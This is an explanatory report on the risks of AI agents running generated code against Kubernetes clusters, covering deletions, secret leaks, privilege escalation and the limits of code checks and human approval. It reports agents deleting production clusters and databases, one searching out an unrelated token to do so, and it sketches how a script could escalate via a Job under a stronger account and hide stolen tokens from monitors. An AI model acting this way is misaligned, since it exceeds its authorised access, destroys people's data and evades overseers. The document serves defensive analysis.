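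The last row of the table covers resource types that administrators add. A CustomResourceDefinition describes such a type and does not belong to a namespace. When someone deletes the definition, Kubernetes deletes all objects of that type, and recreating the definition does not restore them. Deleting a namespace removes only the custom objects inside it and leaves the definition in place.

Many teams describe each database in a custom object, and a controller creates the StatefulSet and storage for it. If the controller sets the custom object as the owner of both, a script that deletes a supposedly unused custom resource definition could take down every team's databases.

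### Deletions that wait

Kubernetes doesn't immediately delete an object that has finalizers, which are entries naming tasks that must finish first. According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, the API server records the time of the delete request, returns status code 202 and keeps the object in a terminating state. The responsible controller does its task and removes its entry. Kubernetes deletes the object once no entries remain.

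A finalizer can delay a deletion but not cancel it. Once the server records the deletion time, that record is permanent and the server accepts no new finalizers. The only way to replace the object is to create a similar one. The delay can still give an administrator time to copy data.

According to Google Cloud, a namespace stays in the terminating state until Kubernetes has deleted its contents and cleared all finalizers, which mark clean-up tasks that must finish first. One unfinished task can therefore hold it there indefinitely. A model asked to fix the stuck namespace might write a script that empties the lists of finalizers. The namespace would then disappear, but the clean-up might never happen. For example, a load balancer outside the cluster could keep running and costing money after Kubernetes no longer has a record of it. The Kubernetes documentation advises against removing finalizers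 by hand unless the person doing so understands their purpose and has completed the clean-up another way.

### From a claim to a disk

Deleting a database's pod doesn't delete its data, because the persistent volume claim and the volume behind it remain. The volume is only a record that points to a real disk, often in a cloud provider's storage, and the data survives as long as that disk isn't deleted.

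Deleting a StatefulSet normally leaves its PersistentVolumeClaims in place, which Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* describes as a choice in favour of data safety. Teams can change this with a retention setting. One option deletes the claims along with the StatefulSet, and another deletes a pod's claim when someone scales the StatefulSet down. With the second option, a script that reduces a database from three pods to one deletes two claims without sending a delete request for them.

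The volume's reclaim policy determines whether its data is kept after a claim is deleted. Kubernetes removes both the volume and the disk behind it if the policy is Delete, but keeps both and marks the volume as released if the policy is Retain.

| A script deletes | Claim | Disk under Delete | Disk under Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database's pod | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The StatefulSet, with default settings | Stays | Stays | Stays |
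| The claim, while a pod uses it | Stays until the pod is gone | Lost after that | Stays |
| The claim, with no pod using it | Goes | Lost | Stays |
| The namespace | Goes | Lost | Stays |

Volumes that Kubernetes creates on request take their reclaim policy from a StorageClass, a template for storage. Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* lists Delete as the default policy, but providers can choose another. Catalyst Cloud's default is Retain, according to its *Persistent volume retention*, so the same script could destroy a database on one company's cluster and leave its disk intact on another's. An administrator can switch an existing volume to Retain, as Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* shows, but a script with permission to change volumes could switch it back.

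The mistake in the third row of the table can go unnoticed for weeks. If a script deletes the claim of a running database, Kubernetes postpones the removal and the database keeps working. Kubernetes removes the claim when it next replaces the pod, perhaps during a routine update, and deletes the disk too if the volume's reclaim policy is Delete. The StatefulSet then creates a new claim, and the database starts with an empty disk. Until the pod is replaced, anyone who notices the claim's `Terminating` status can still save the data by copying it or switching the policy to Retain.

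Deleting a whole cluster can destroy less stored data than deleting its persistent volume claims first. On Catalyst Cloud, disks survive if someone deletes the cluster while its claims still exist, whatever the reclaim policy. A script that deletes every claim before the cluster would also delete the disks if their reclaim policy is Delete.

The Retain policy keeps a disk from being deleted along with its claim, but a script can still log in to the database and delete the tables.

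### Deleting the shop's namespace

Suppose `shop` contains the Deployment `web`, a StatefulSet for the order database, a Secret with the database password, and network rules. The team keeps all the definitions except the Secret in Git, a system that records every version of a file. A program called Flux compares the cluster with Git and corrects any differences. The database's disk has the policy Delete. The database is backed up to storage outside the cluster every night at 02:00. The shop takes about 30 orders an hour.

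At 16:00, a script meant for the `shop-test` namespace deletes `shop` instead. The `shop` namespace enters the terminating state, in which it accepts no new objects, and its pods stop. Once the database's pod is gone, Kubernetes removes the database's persistent volume claim, then the volume and its disk. Persistent volumes don't belong to any namespace, but this one's reclaim policy causes it to be deleted with its claim.

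If the namespace is also defined in Git, Flux recreates it and its contents within minutes, but this restores much less than it seems to.

| Contents of `shop` | Source for recovery | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, StatefulSet and network rules | Git | Any change that nobody recorded in Git |
| Database password | A password manager or a backup of the cluster's objects | Nothing, if a copy exists |
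| Orders up to 02:00 | The nightly backup | Nothing |
| Orders from 02:00 to 16:00 | None | About 420 orders |
| Pod logs and events | A log store outside the cluster, if the team has one | Everything, if it doesn't |

The third `web` pod from the earlier scaling request is one such unrecorded change. The operator's script changed the cluster but not Git, so Flux scales `web` back to two pods.

The recreated StatefulSet gets a new, empty disk. If the team has also restored the password, the pods may all show as healthy and the shop may begin taking orders again. An agent that checks only whether the pods are running could then report the repair as complete. Any new orders go into the new database, which somebody has to merge with the backup. It is safer to pause Flux and keep the shop offline until the old data is back.

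Under Retain, the disk would still hold all the orders up to 16:00. Kubernetes would not connect it to the new database automatically, because the volume would still refer to the deleted claim. An administrator would have to remove that reference and create a claim that names the old volume, preferably before the StatefulSet creates a claim for an empty volume. This recovery would be slower than an automatic restart but would lose no stored orders.

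### Accidental deletions on Kubernetes

HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes how a member of the company gave the coding agent Claude Code kubectl access to a production cluster while waiting for a flight to take off. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted the CI system, which automatically builds and tests the company's code.

Rebuilding the system took half the flight. The satellite internet was too slow to load web pages, so colleagues sent the necessary secrets over WhatsApp. That restored the service but put the secrets in a chat history, where they may have remained. The agent had made its change directly on the cluster, so there was no Git commit to revert. The amount of manual work suggests that Git didn't contain everything needed to recreate the system.

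HelixML blames "a bad judgment call" by the agent, combined with broad permissions and no human review. It doesn't say what task the agent had or which objects it deleted, so it's unclear whether the agent misunderstood the request or chose a drastic repair. HelixML also doesn't say whether any stored data was lost. It describes the CI system's volume as years old, so the disk may have survived.

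HelixML argues that the same credential can resize a volume and delete a namespace. This was presumably true of its own credential, but RBAC can allow `patch` without `delete`. The company has since replaced the agent's kubectl access with pull requests that a person must accept. It sells the agent software it uses for this, so it has a reason to present the incident as an argument for that approach.

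Forrester (2026) reports more extensive damage in *The Day Claude Code Deleted My Cluster*, the summary of a talk at the devopsdays conference in Portland. He gave Claude Code full access, stepped away for about thirty seconds and returned to a wrecked cluster. Two troubleshooting sessions later, the agent was supposed to be helping with the recovery but disabled the network cards on nearly every Linux machine in the environment. In a later incident, it deleted 250 clusters.

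The damage during recovery is the most useful detail, because an agent that has just broken a system often has to repair it with the same permissions, when the system is even less familiar. The summary omits the technical causes of the three failures, how he recovered, and what the 250 clusters were for. Without that last detail, the severity of the loss is unclear, since it would be a disaster if the clusters were in production but might mean only an afternoon's lost work if they were for practice.

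### Accidental deletions on other infrastructure

The best documented case of data loss happened outside Kubernetes, at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database, hosted by the company Railway. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6.

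In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a small problem led to the deletion. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file.

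Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens were not limited to particular operations or environments. The agent deleted the volume with one API request, which took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The volume held both production data and its own backups, so both were lost. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane restored that copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane wrote his account before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad cites the company's explanation that the data came from offsite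 backups it keeps for disasters.

Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only website deletions. Railway extended it to the API after the PocketOS incident. Kubernetes has no comparable undo period for its objects.

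When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This answer, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are better established, and either would also have been dangerous with a careless human.

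On a cluster, deleting a claim under the Delete policy would have much the same effect as deleting the Railway volume, although Kubernetes would wait until no pod was using the claim.

The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is more disputed. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* summarises a *Financial Times* report in which unnamed Amazon employees said that the company's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage of one system in parts of mainland China. Kiro normally needs two people's approval, but it had its operator's permissions, which human error had made broader than expected.

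Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The event did not affect storage or databases. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage and said it had added mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

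The two accounts disagree about blame, but both describe access that was broader than intended. Amazon doesn't say in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. A wrong permission setting can allow a deletion, but a person or program still has to initiate it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the outage, though this doesn't show that a person would have chosen the same repair. Neither account reports any permanent loss of customer data.

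### How much the incidents can show

These cases show that agents can delete production systems while trying to complete ordinary tasks, but not how often this happens. Nobody has published the number of agents with write access to production clusters, or the number of deletions they carry out correctly, so there is no way to calculate a failure rate.

The cases are also a biased sample. HelixML had a product to promote, Forrester had a talk to give, and Crane was in a public dispute with two suppliers. Companies have little reason to write about a deleted namespace they restored or an agent that cleaned up old Jobs without trouble. Serious failures may also be missing, since companies can have legal or commercial reasons to keep them private.

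None of the accounts describes generated Python calling the Kubernetes API. HelixML's agent used kubectl, and the PocketOS agent sent a request to a different API. The accounts of Forrester's case and the AWS outage don't specify how the agents made their changes. The PocketOS deletion is the closest comparison because the agent wrote its own API request instead of using a reviewed tool. A Python script could send the same kind of request in a loop, but the incidents provide no evidence that scripts cause more deletions than commands do.

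### Backups that survive a deletion

People also delete clusters by accident. According to iximiuz Labs' *Incident file*, which recounts a 2019 conference talk, Spotify engineers twice accidentally deleted most of the company's production clusters while moving services to Google's cloud, but users barely noticed.

Spotify was still running the services on its old platform, so none of them depended on a single cluster. It also kept the service definitions and settings outside the clusters, so engineers could rebuild the clusters. The second deletion came from automation that the team was introducing to prevent accidents like the first. Afterwards, Spotify defined its clusters in code, ran more of them and began using Ark (now called Velero), which can back up both Kubernetes objects and the contents of volumes.

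A backup of only the Kubernetes objects would restore the shop's Secret but not its orders. Copying the database's disk to another region won't protect the orders if the system also copies deletions. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's infrastructure, and copies in another region did not prevent the loss. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

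Backups inside Kubernetes can have the same weakness as those at PocketOS. A volume snapshot, a copy of a disk at one moment, is represented by an object in the same namespace as the disk's claim. Deleting the namespace deletes that object and, depending on the snapshot's deletion policy, can delete the stored copy too. A backup outside the cluster is safer, but only if the script can't reach it. If the storage password is in a Secret that the agent's service account can read, a script could delete the backups as well as the database.

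The team also has to try restoring its backups. A restore into an empty test namespace would reveal a missing password or an incomplete copy before an emergency, and show how long a restore takes. If backups ran every hour instead of every night, the shop would lose at most about 30 orders in the 16:00 deletion instead of 420.

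## Secret theft and privilege escalation

Anyone who copies a password can log in with it until someone replaces it in every system that uses it. Restoring a backup can recover a deleted database, but it doesn't undo this kind of theft. Stolen credentials also allow privilege escalation, in which a program or person gains permissions beyond those of the account they started with.

### Credentials within a script's reach

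If the agent's service account can read Secrets in the `shop` namespace, a script can get the database password with one request.

The script also has the service account's token before it makes any request, because Kubernetes by default puts the token in every pod as a file that any code in the container can read. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* recommends turning off this default for pods that don't call the API, but a pod that runs Kubernetes scripts needs some way to authenticate. A script that can read Secrets may also find an older kind of token stored in them, which never expires and may belong to a different account.

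Programs also receive passwords and keys through environment variables, settings that any code in the same process can read. KubeIntellect's *Configuration Reference* shows that V2's variables include the key for its model provider, the database password and the keys that users present to KubeIntellect. A thief with the provider's key could run up a bill but couldn't access the cluster. An administrator's KubeIntellect key is more dangerous, because its holder can ask the agent for a change and then approve it. V2 doesn't run generated Python, but V1 runs it in the application's process, where it can read all the application's variables.

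The fourth kind of credential gives access to the cloud provider's services. A cluster's machines or pods often have a cloud identity, for example to read files from cloud storage. Programs get temporary credentials for it from a metadata service, a network address reachable from inside the machine. RBAC doesn't govern these credentials, so a script whose service account can only list pods might still be able to delete the shop's disks through the cloud provider's API.

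An agent on an engineer's laptop may not use a restricted service account. If someone installs V2 there, it uses the engineer's own configuration file and has the engineer's permissions.

### How a secret gets out

A script can leak a password just by printing it. Suppose a user asks why `web` can't log in to its database, and the script reads the Secret to check that it has an entry called `password`. `print(list(secret.data))` prints only the names of the entries, while `print(secret.data)` prints their values too. The agent adds the output to the model's context, so if an outside company runs the model, printing `secret.data` sends that company the password.

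Copies of the password may also remain in the system's own records. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, KubeIntellect's first version saves agents' outputs and tool responses in a database so that a session can resume later. V2 can also record its model calls in a separate tracing service. Removing the password from the chat would not remove it from the database or the tracing service. While the password stays in the model's context, a planted instruction could also get the model to repeat it or use it in another script.

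A pre-written tool can avoid exposing secret values by following a fixed rule. KubeIntellect's tool for ConfigMaps and Secrets, for example, reports only the names of their entries. A generated script follows such a rule only if the model happens to include it.

The best figures on accidental printing of credentials come from agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found 520 skills with credential problems. Of the 1,371 problems caused by carelessness rather than malice, 1,007 (73%) came from printed output.

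That percentage describes the leaks they found, not how often skills leak. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) estimates that only about 0.3% of all skills leak a credential. An automated search flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the collection, for possibly printing one. In 433 of these, the code near the print statement seemed to involve a credential, but a manual check found a real secret in only 22. The rest printed things like a host name, a file path or a masked value. A sample of the less obvious cases suggests about 125 more leaks, which are included in the 0.3% estimate.

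The search examined code without running it, so it would miss secrets that appear only at run time. Neither study covered Kubernetes, and most skills have no reason to handle a cluster's passwords. Scripts that diagnose login failures do have a reason, so the rate among them could be higher.

In five of the six leaks in that sample, the code read the secret in one function or file and printed it in another. A person who checks only a script's print statements could easily miss this kind of leak.

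A script can also send a secret over the network. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed attackers doing this after the web application flaw React2Shell became public in December 2025. The attackers broke into containers, encoded files of cloud credentials as text and sent them out in ordinary web requests. A script written without malicious intent could leak a password in the same way, for instance by posting a full error report to a team's chat service.

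The remaining way a password can leak is through an object that more people can read. Suppose `web` fails because its reference to the password Secret has a typo. A model might fix this by writing the password itself into the Deployment. The shop works again, but everyone who can read Deployments in `shop` can read the password, including people with no access to Secrets. Correcting the Deployment later doesn't fully undo this, because the old ReplicaSets still contain the password.

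Secrets can also leak through ConfigMaps, annotations and pod logs. An attacker who can read any of these could plant an instruction that makes the agent copy a password there, then read the password without the script connecting to an outside network.

### Permissions that give more than their names suggest

An administrator who wants to limit these leaks has to know which permissions can expose credentials, and the permissions' names don't reliably show this. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists the main permissions whose risks are easy to miss.

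The `list` verb returns the full contents of every matching Secret, not just their names. The `watch` verb also returns full contents, and reports changes as they happen. Code that is denied `get` can therefore still read Secrets if it is allowed either `list` or `watch`.

Permission to create pods, or objects that create pods, gives indirect access to most of a namespace. A pod can load any Secret in its namespace and run under any service account there. The API server checks whether the caller may create the pod, but not whether the caller may read the Secrets or use the service account that the pod specifies. Permission to change an existing Deployment has much the same effect, because a script can add a Secret to its pods or switch them to a service account with more permissions. The Kubernetes documentation says that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak".

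If the cluster also accepts privileged pods, which have extensive access to their node, anyone who creates one can take over that machine. Kubernetes' stricter pod security standards block privileged pods, but they still let ordinary pods load Secrets.

The most misleading permission is probably `get` on `nodes/proxy`, which monitoring tools often have so that they can read metrics. It gives access to the kubelet, the program on each node that starts containers and can also run commands inside them. Callers can send these commands over WebSocket, a two-way connection that begins with an HTTP GET request, so the kubelet checks only for the verb `get` before running them. Direct requests to the kubelet also bypass the API server's audit log and admission control.

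The security researcher Graham Helton reported this to the Kubernetes project, which closed the report as intended behaviour. He found 69 affected Helm charts, the packages people use to install software on Kubernetes. Kubernetes (2026) has since made narrower permissions a standard feature of version 1.36, so a monitoring tool can read measurements with `nodes/metrics` alone. Existing grants of `nodes/proxy` still work, so an upgraded cluster remains at risk until someone also changes the roles.

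The other permissions mostly let an account take on another identity or change the rules that limit it.

| Permission | What the holder gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `escalate` on roles | Any permission, by adding it to a role | The server normally rejects a role with more permissions than its author has, but this verb lifts the restriction |
| `bind` on roles | The permissions of a stronger existing role | The server normally stops people from assigning permissions they lack, and this verb lifts that restriction too |
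| `impersonate` | The permissions of any user or account it covers | The server applies the named identity's permissions instead of the caller's |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | A working token for another service account | The server doesn't require the caller to have that account's permissions |
| Creating and approving certificate requests for API clients | A login certificate under another name, even that of a Kubernetes component | The server takes the caller's name from the certificate |
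| Control of admission webhooks | Copies of objects that others create or change, and sometimes the ability to alter them | The server sends these objects to the address in the webhook's configuration |
| `patch` on namespaces | Looser pod security, or access through network rules | Both can depend on the namespace's labels |
| `create` on persistent volumes | Access to files on a node | A volume can point to a folder on the node itself |

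The first two also require permission to edit roles or create bindings. Google Cloud advises against giving service accounts any of these rights over RBAC objects.

Some of these permissions can cause harm without an attacker. If a user asks for tidier namespace labels, a script might delete the label that enforces strict pod security in `shop`. Nothing visible would break, but the server might then accept a privileged pod that it would have rejected before.

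### How common excessive permissions are

Excessive permissions are common in Kubernetes applications. Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis (*KubeKeeper*) scanned the configuration files of 498 applications and found that 202 (41%) had permissions that could expose Secrets unnecessarily. Of those 202, 84% could read Secrets directly and 79% could reach them indirectly, by controlling what runs in the cluster. At least 63% must therefore have had both kinds of access, so removing their direct read access would not have been enough to protect the Secrets.

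RBAC Atlas (2026), an automated scan from June 2026, rated at least one permission as critical in 171 of 257 open-source projects, or 84% of the 203 that had any RBAC permissions. Both scans measure what an application's permissions allow, not whether anyone misused them, and an automated rating doesn't always account for a program's need for broad access. For example, a tool that renews certificates may have to write Secrets.

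Tools for AI agents can also have excessive permissions by default. The installation package for kagent-tools, a set of Kubernetes tools for agents, gives its service account `cluster-admin` unless the operator changes the setting. In February 2026, the project added a read-only option that blocks access to Secrets unless the operator allows it. Operators have to turn this option on themselves.

Attackers look for service accounts. In 2025, Unit 42 saw suspicious activity that might indicate service account token theft in 22% of the cloud environments it monitored. These were alerts, not confirmed thefts, and Unit 42 is part of a company that sells protection against such attacks.

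In one of its confirmed cases, from mid-2025, attackers whom Unit 42 links to North Korea tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency exchange and took over the developer's cloud session. They used the session to start a pod in the production cluster and obtained a service account token from that pod. The account was used for automated software releases and had broad permissions. With this one token, the attackers listed Secrets, put a backdoor in a production pod and moved on to the exchange's cloud systems, where they stole millions in cryptocurrency. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that runs scripts under a similar account would give an attacker the same opportunity.

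### A Job in KubeIntellect V2

KubeIntellect V2 has more carefully limited permissions than many of these projects. According to KubeIntellect, its standard role can read pods, ConfigMaps, Deployments and other objects across the cluster, but deliberately excludes Secrets. An optional role adds write permissions, including creating Jobs and changing Deployments.

The optional role reopens access to Secrets. Suppose an operator asks V2 to create a Job in `shop` that loads the database password as an environment variable and prints it. Kubernetes creates the Job's pod, and the node fetches the Secret and passes it to the container. V2 then reads the pod's log, which its standard role allows, and the password enters the model's context even though V2's service account never requested the Secret.

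The Job could also run under another service account. V2 doesn't let operators delete anything, but if `shop` has an account for software releases that can delete Deployments, code in a Job running under that account can use its token to delete them.

V2 has three protections that might stop this.

The approval gate pauses before every write, including the creation of a Job. It helps most when text planted in a log prompted the request, because an honest user can then refuse it. But the user may miss the problem, because Jobs often load passwords for good reasons, such as backing up a database. As with V1, a hostile operator can approve the request.

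V2 also blocks commands that target Secrets, service accounts or certain namespaces, including its own, which holds the model provider's key, and several used to run the cluster. This protects the most valuable credentials, but `shop` isn't on the default list. KubeIntellect describes the filter as checking the kind of object a command names, so a command that creates a Job to load a Secret would probably pass because it names a Job.

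In production, V2 also turns off `exec`, the permission to run commands inside existing pods. KubeIntellect calls this "the single most important secret-protection control", because a user with `exec` could read the provider's key from V2's own container. But the Job doesn't need `exec`, since it starts a new container with its own command.

Leaving out the optional role closes this route completely, but V2 then cannot repair anything. Removing only the right to create Jobs would not be enough, because the role also allows changes to Deployments. A compromise is to grant write access only in namespaces without valuable Secrets or powerful service accounts.

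Rostamipoor and colleagues propose a more technical remedy, KubeKeeper, which encrypts each Secret and gives the key only to pods explicitly authorised to use it. A new Job without authorisation would receive only the encrypted text. However, KubeKeeper wouldn't necessarily stop the Job from running under a more privileged service account, and the researchers assume that the attacker can't change RBAC rules.

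### One script for the whole chain

In V2, the password theft takes at least two commands, one to create the Job and one to read its log. The first needs approval, and the program around the model can inspect both. An agent with tools only for reading logs and scaling Deployments couldn't create the Job.

In a single run, a generated Python script under the same service account could read the role bindings to find the service account with the most permissions in `shop`, create a Job under that account, wait for it to finish and use the result in its next request. A single approval could cover all of these steps. V2's filter would not stop them, because it checks kubectl commands and the script would call the API directly.

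If the API server rejects one request, the code can try another account or namespace, so an attacker who planted the instruction doesn't need to know in advance which request will work.

Generated code can keep data out of the model's context, which is normally an advantage but makes this kind of theft harder to notice. The script can hold a stolen token in a variable, use it and print only "Repair complete". Software that monitors the model's conversation would not detect the token. The API server's audit log would still record requests made with the token, but under the name of the account it was issued to.

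Malware already combines some of these steps in a single Python program. Unit 42 describes a worm that installs a file called `kube.py` when it detects that it is inside a Kubernetes cluster. The file collects credentials and uses the API to find out what the cluster contains. Criminals supplied that program, so it doesn't show that a model would write one on request or how often a manipulated agent would do so.

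An agent could also build such a chain while trying to be helpful, much as the PocketOS agent looked for a more powerful token. If a user asks for a database repair and the agent's account can't read the password, the agent might write a Job that runs under an account that can. The user might see only that the repair worked, while the password remained in the Job's log.

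## Checks on the code before it runs

A single script can find an account with more permissions, use it and hide the result before anyone can step in, so people have to inspect the code and stop the script before it starts. KubeIntellect's first version has several checks for this, but an ordinary clean-up script can pass all of them.

### A script that deletes idle Deployments

Suppose a user asks the agent to remove the Deployments in `shop` that nobody uses any more. The model assumes that an unused Deployment is one with no pods ready to take requests, and writes this:

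```python
import json
from kubernetes import client, config

def delete_idle_deployments(namespace):
    config.load_incluster_config()
    apps = client.AppsV1Api()
    deleted = []
    for d in apps.list_namespaced_deployment(namespace).items:
        if not d.status.ready_replicas:
            apps.delete_namespaced_deployment(d.metadata.name, namespace)
            deleted.append(d.metadata.name)
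    return {"status": "success", "data": deleted}

print(json.dumps(delete_idle_deployments("shop")))
```

Every function this code calls exists, and the test for ready pods works as intended. But the code doesn't name any Deployment, so what it deletes depends on the state of the cluster. Suppose `shop` contains `web` and two abandoned test Deployments scaled to zero.

| State of `shop` when the script runs | Deployments deleted |
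|---|---|
| `web` is healthy | The two test Deployments |
| A colleague created a Deployment a few seconds ago | The two test Deployments and the new one |
| The database is down, so every `web` pod fails its readiness check | The two test Deployments and `web` |

In the last case, the shop would have recovered by itself once the database came back. Now someone has to recreate `web` first.

### What each check reads and misses

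KubeIntellect describes four checks that involve reading the code. It also describes a time limit for test runs and a checksum for saved files, but neither examines what the code is meant to do.

| Check | What it looks at | What it can do | Result for the clean-up script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | Names taken from `kubernetes.client` | Return the code to the model | Passes |
| Risk rules | A few dangerous patterns | Add a warning to the approval prompt | Probably no warning |
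| Approval gate | Whatever the user notices | Stop the script | Depends on the user |
| Import ban | Imports, function calls and file access | Refuse to load the saved tool | Passes |

The name check is a form of static analysis, the inspection of code without running it. Python's `ast` module parses the script into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements. The check then compares every name that follows `client.` with a list of about 100 known classes and objects. If the script uses a nonexistent class, such as `client.DeleteEverythingApi`, the model has to correct the code. The clean-up script takes only `AppsV1Api` from the client, which is a real class, so it passes.

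This check mainly prevents crashes. It doesn't cover functions called through a variable, so the invented `apps.scale_deployment` from the earlier example would pass. It can also reject correct code, because its list has about 100 classes and the official client has several hundred.

The risk rules flag deletions without a namespace, cluster-wide calls such as `delete_namespace` and `drain_node`, the removal of resource limits, and the words `cluster-admin` and `impersonate`. When a rule matches, KubeIntellect puts a warning at the top of the approval prompt. It doesn't block the script, since a user may intend to delete a namespace.

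The clean-up script specifies a namespace, so the rule for unlimited deletions doesn't apply, even though the script could delete every Deployment in that namespace. The keywords also don't cover some ways of gaining permissions. For example, a script can create a Job under a service account with more permissions without containing either word.

Matching function names can also produce misleading warnings and miss risky operations. If the rule for `delete_namespace` is a plain text search, it also matches `delete_namespaced_deployment`, and users would see the same warning on almost every script that deletes something. The official client has no `drain_node` function, so a script that drains a node normally evicts its pods one at a time. A rule for `drain_node` would match only if the model happened to write a function with that name.

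If the user approves the script, KubeIntellect tests it by running it on the live cluster. The import ban is applied only later, when the application loads its saved tools at start-up or on request. This order contradicts KubeIntellect's claim that every tool passes all its controls before it can run on the cluster. A script with a banned import could do its damage during the test, before KubeIntellect refuses to load it.

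The ban covers libraries such as `subprocess`, `socket`, `requests` and `pickle`, functions such as `eval()` and `os.system()`, and opening files for writing. Kubernetes tools rarely need any of these, so the ban causes few false alarms. The clean-up script, for example, imports only `json` and the Kubernetes client.

### Why banning network libraries is not enough

Banning imports of `requests` and `socket` doesn't stop a tool from using the network, because the Kubernetes client is itself a network library. When the tool calls `delete_namespaced_deployment`, the client opens a connection and sends an HTTP request to the API server. The import ban doesn't catch this because it covers only the tool's own file. If it also covered the client's code, it would block the client, and the tools could no longer manage the cluster.

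The ban makes it harder for a tool to contact other servers, but a tool could still use the Kubernetes client to create a pod with network access. According to KubeIntellect, the ban also stops a tampered tool from reading arbitrary files. However, the rule the paper lists covers only opening files for writing, so a tool could probably still read the service account's token.

Code can also reach forbidden functions through permitted libraries. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes this flaw in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI filtered the code for dangerous operations, but some of the permitted libraries had imported modules that could run system commands. The generated code could call those modules through the permitted libraries.

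The maintainers released a fix in July 2024 and confirmed on 20 November that it stopped the original attack. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new version of the attack that still worked. NVIDIA concludes that filters are useful as an extra layer but can't be the main protection. The case involved data analysis, but KubeIntellect's ban also relies on recognising forbidden names in code that can call large libraries.

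In IBM's first penetration test, on an assistant that fixes software bugs, Eykholt and colleagues found a similar weakness in the checks on shell commands. They got past both the assistant's lists of permitted and forbidden commands and the user approval it relied on.

### What static analysis cannot decide

A more thorough scan would catch more harmful scripts, but no scan can give the right answer for every program. If a checker could always correctly predict whether a script will delete `web`, someone could write a script that gives its own code to the checker, stops if the checker predicts a deletion, and deletes `web` if it doesn't. The prediction would be wrong either way, so such a checker can't exist.

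The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that, for any question about what programs do, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs.

A checker can still be useful if it rejects everything it can't prove safe. For example, it could reject any script that deletes objects in a loop. This would stop the clean-up script, but also many legitimate ones.

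A checker could correctly work out that the clean-up script deletes every Deployment in `shop` with no ready pods, but it couldn't tell from the code which Deployments those will be. To find out, the agent could first run a read-only script that lists the matching Deployments with their unique IDs. After the user approved the list, a second script would delete only those objects. If `web` lost its ready pods after the list was made, the second script wouldn't delete it.

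### How often people approve requests

KubeIntellect calls user approval its "primary and most important control". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts in 15 commercial or otherwise widely used agent systems. Most of these systems ask about one command or call at a time.

The evaluation by Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini included 40 initial clarifications and 118 later prompts, together about four for every five requests. They don't separate approvals from questions or report how often users refused, so the figures don't show whether users caught any harmful code.

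The tested version seems not to have asked for approval before every run. The system ran 117 scripts during the evaluation, so if each had needed its own approval, only one of the 118 later prompts would have been left for everything else.

Surveys suggest that many people don't read approval requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use AI agents. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, so a deletion on a cluster may get more attention than a routine command.

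Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully check all or nearly all of an agent's code, 61% often let some kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving a Kubernetes script involves both kinds of review, because whoever accepts the code also accepts every request it will send.

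Just over half of the developers (51%) found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The clean-up script is only about a dozen lines long, but a reviewer has to know that a Deployment in daily use can briefly have no ready pods.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure how well people review requests, researchers have to include harmful ones and count how many get approved.

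### How often people catch harmful requests

Four recent experiments did this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet.

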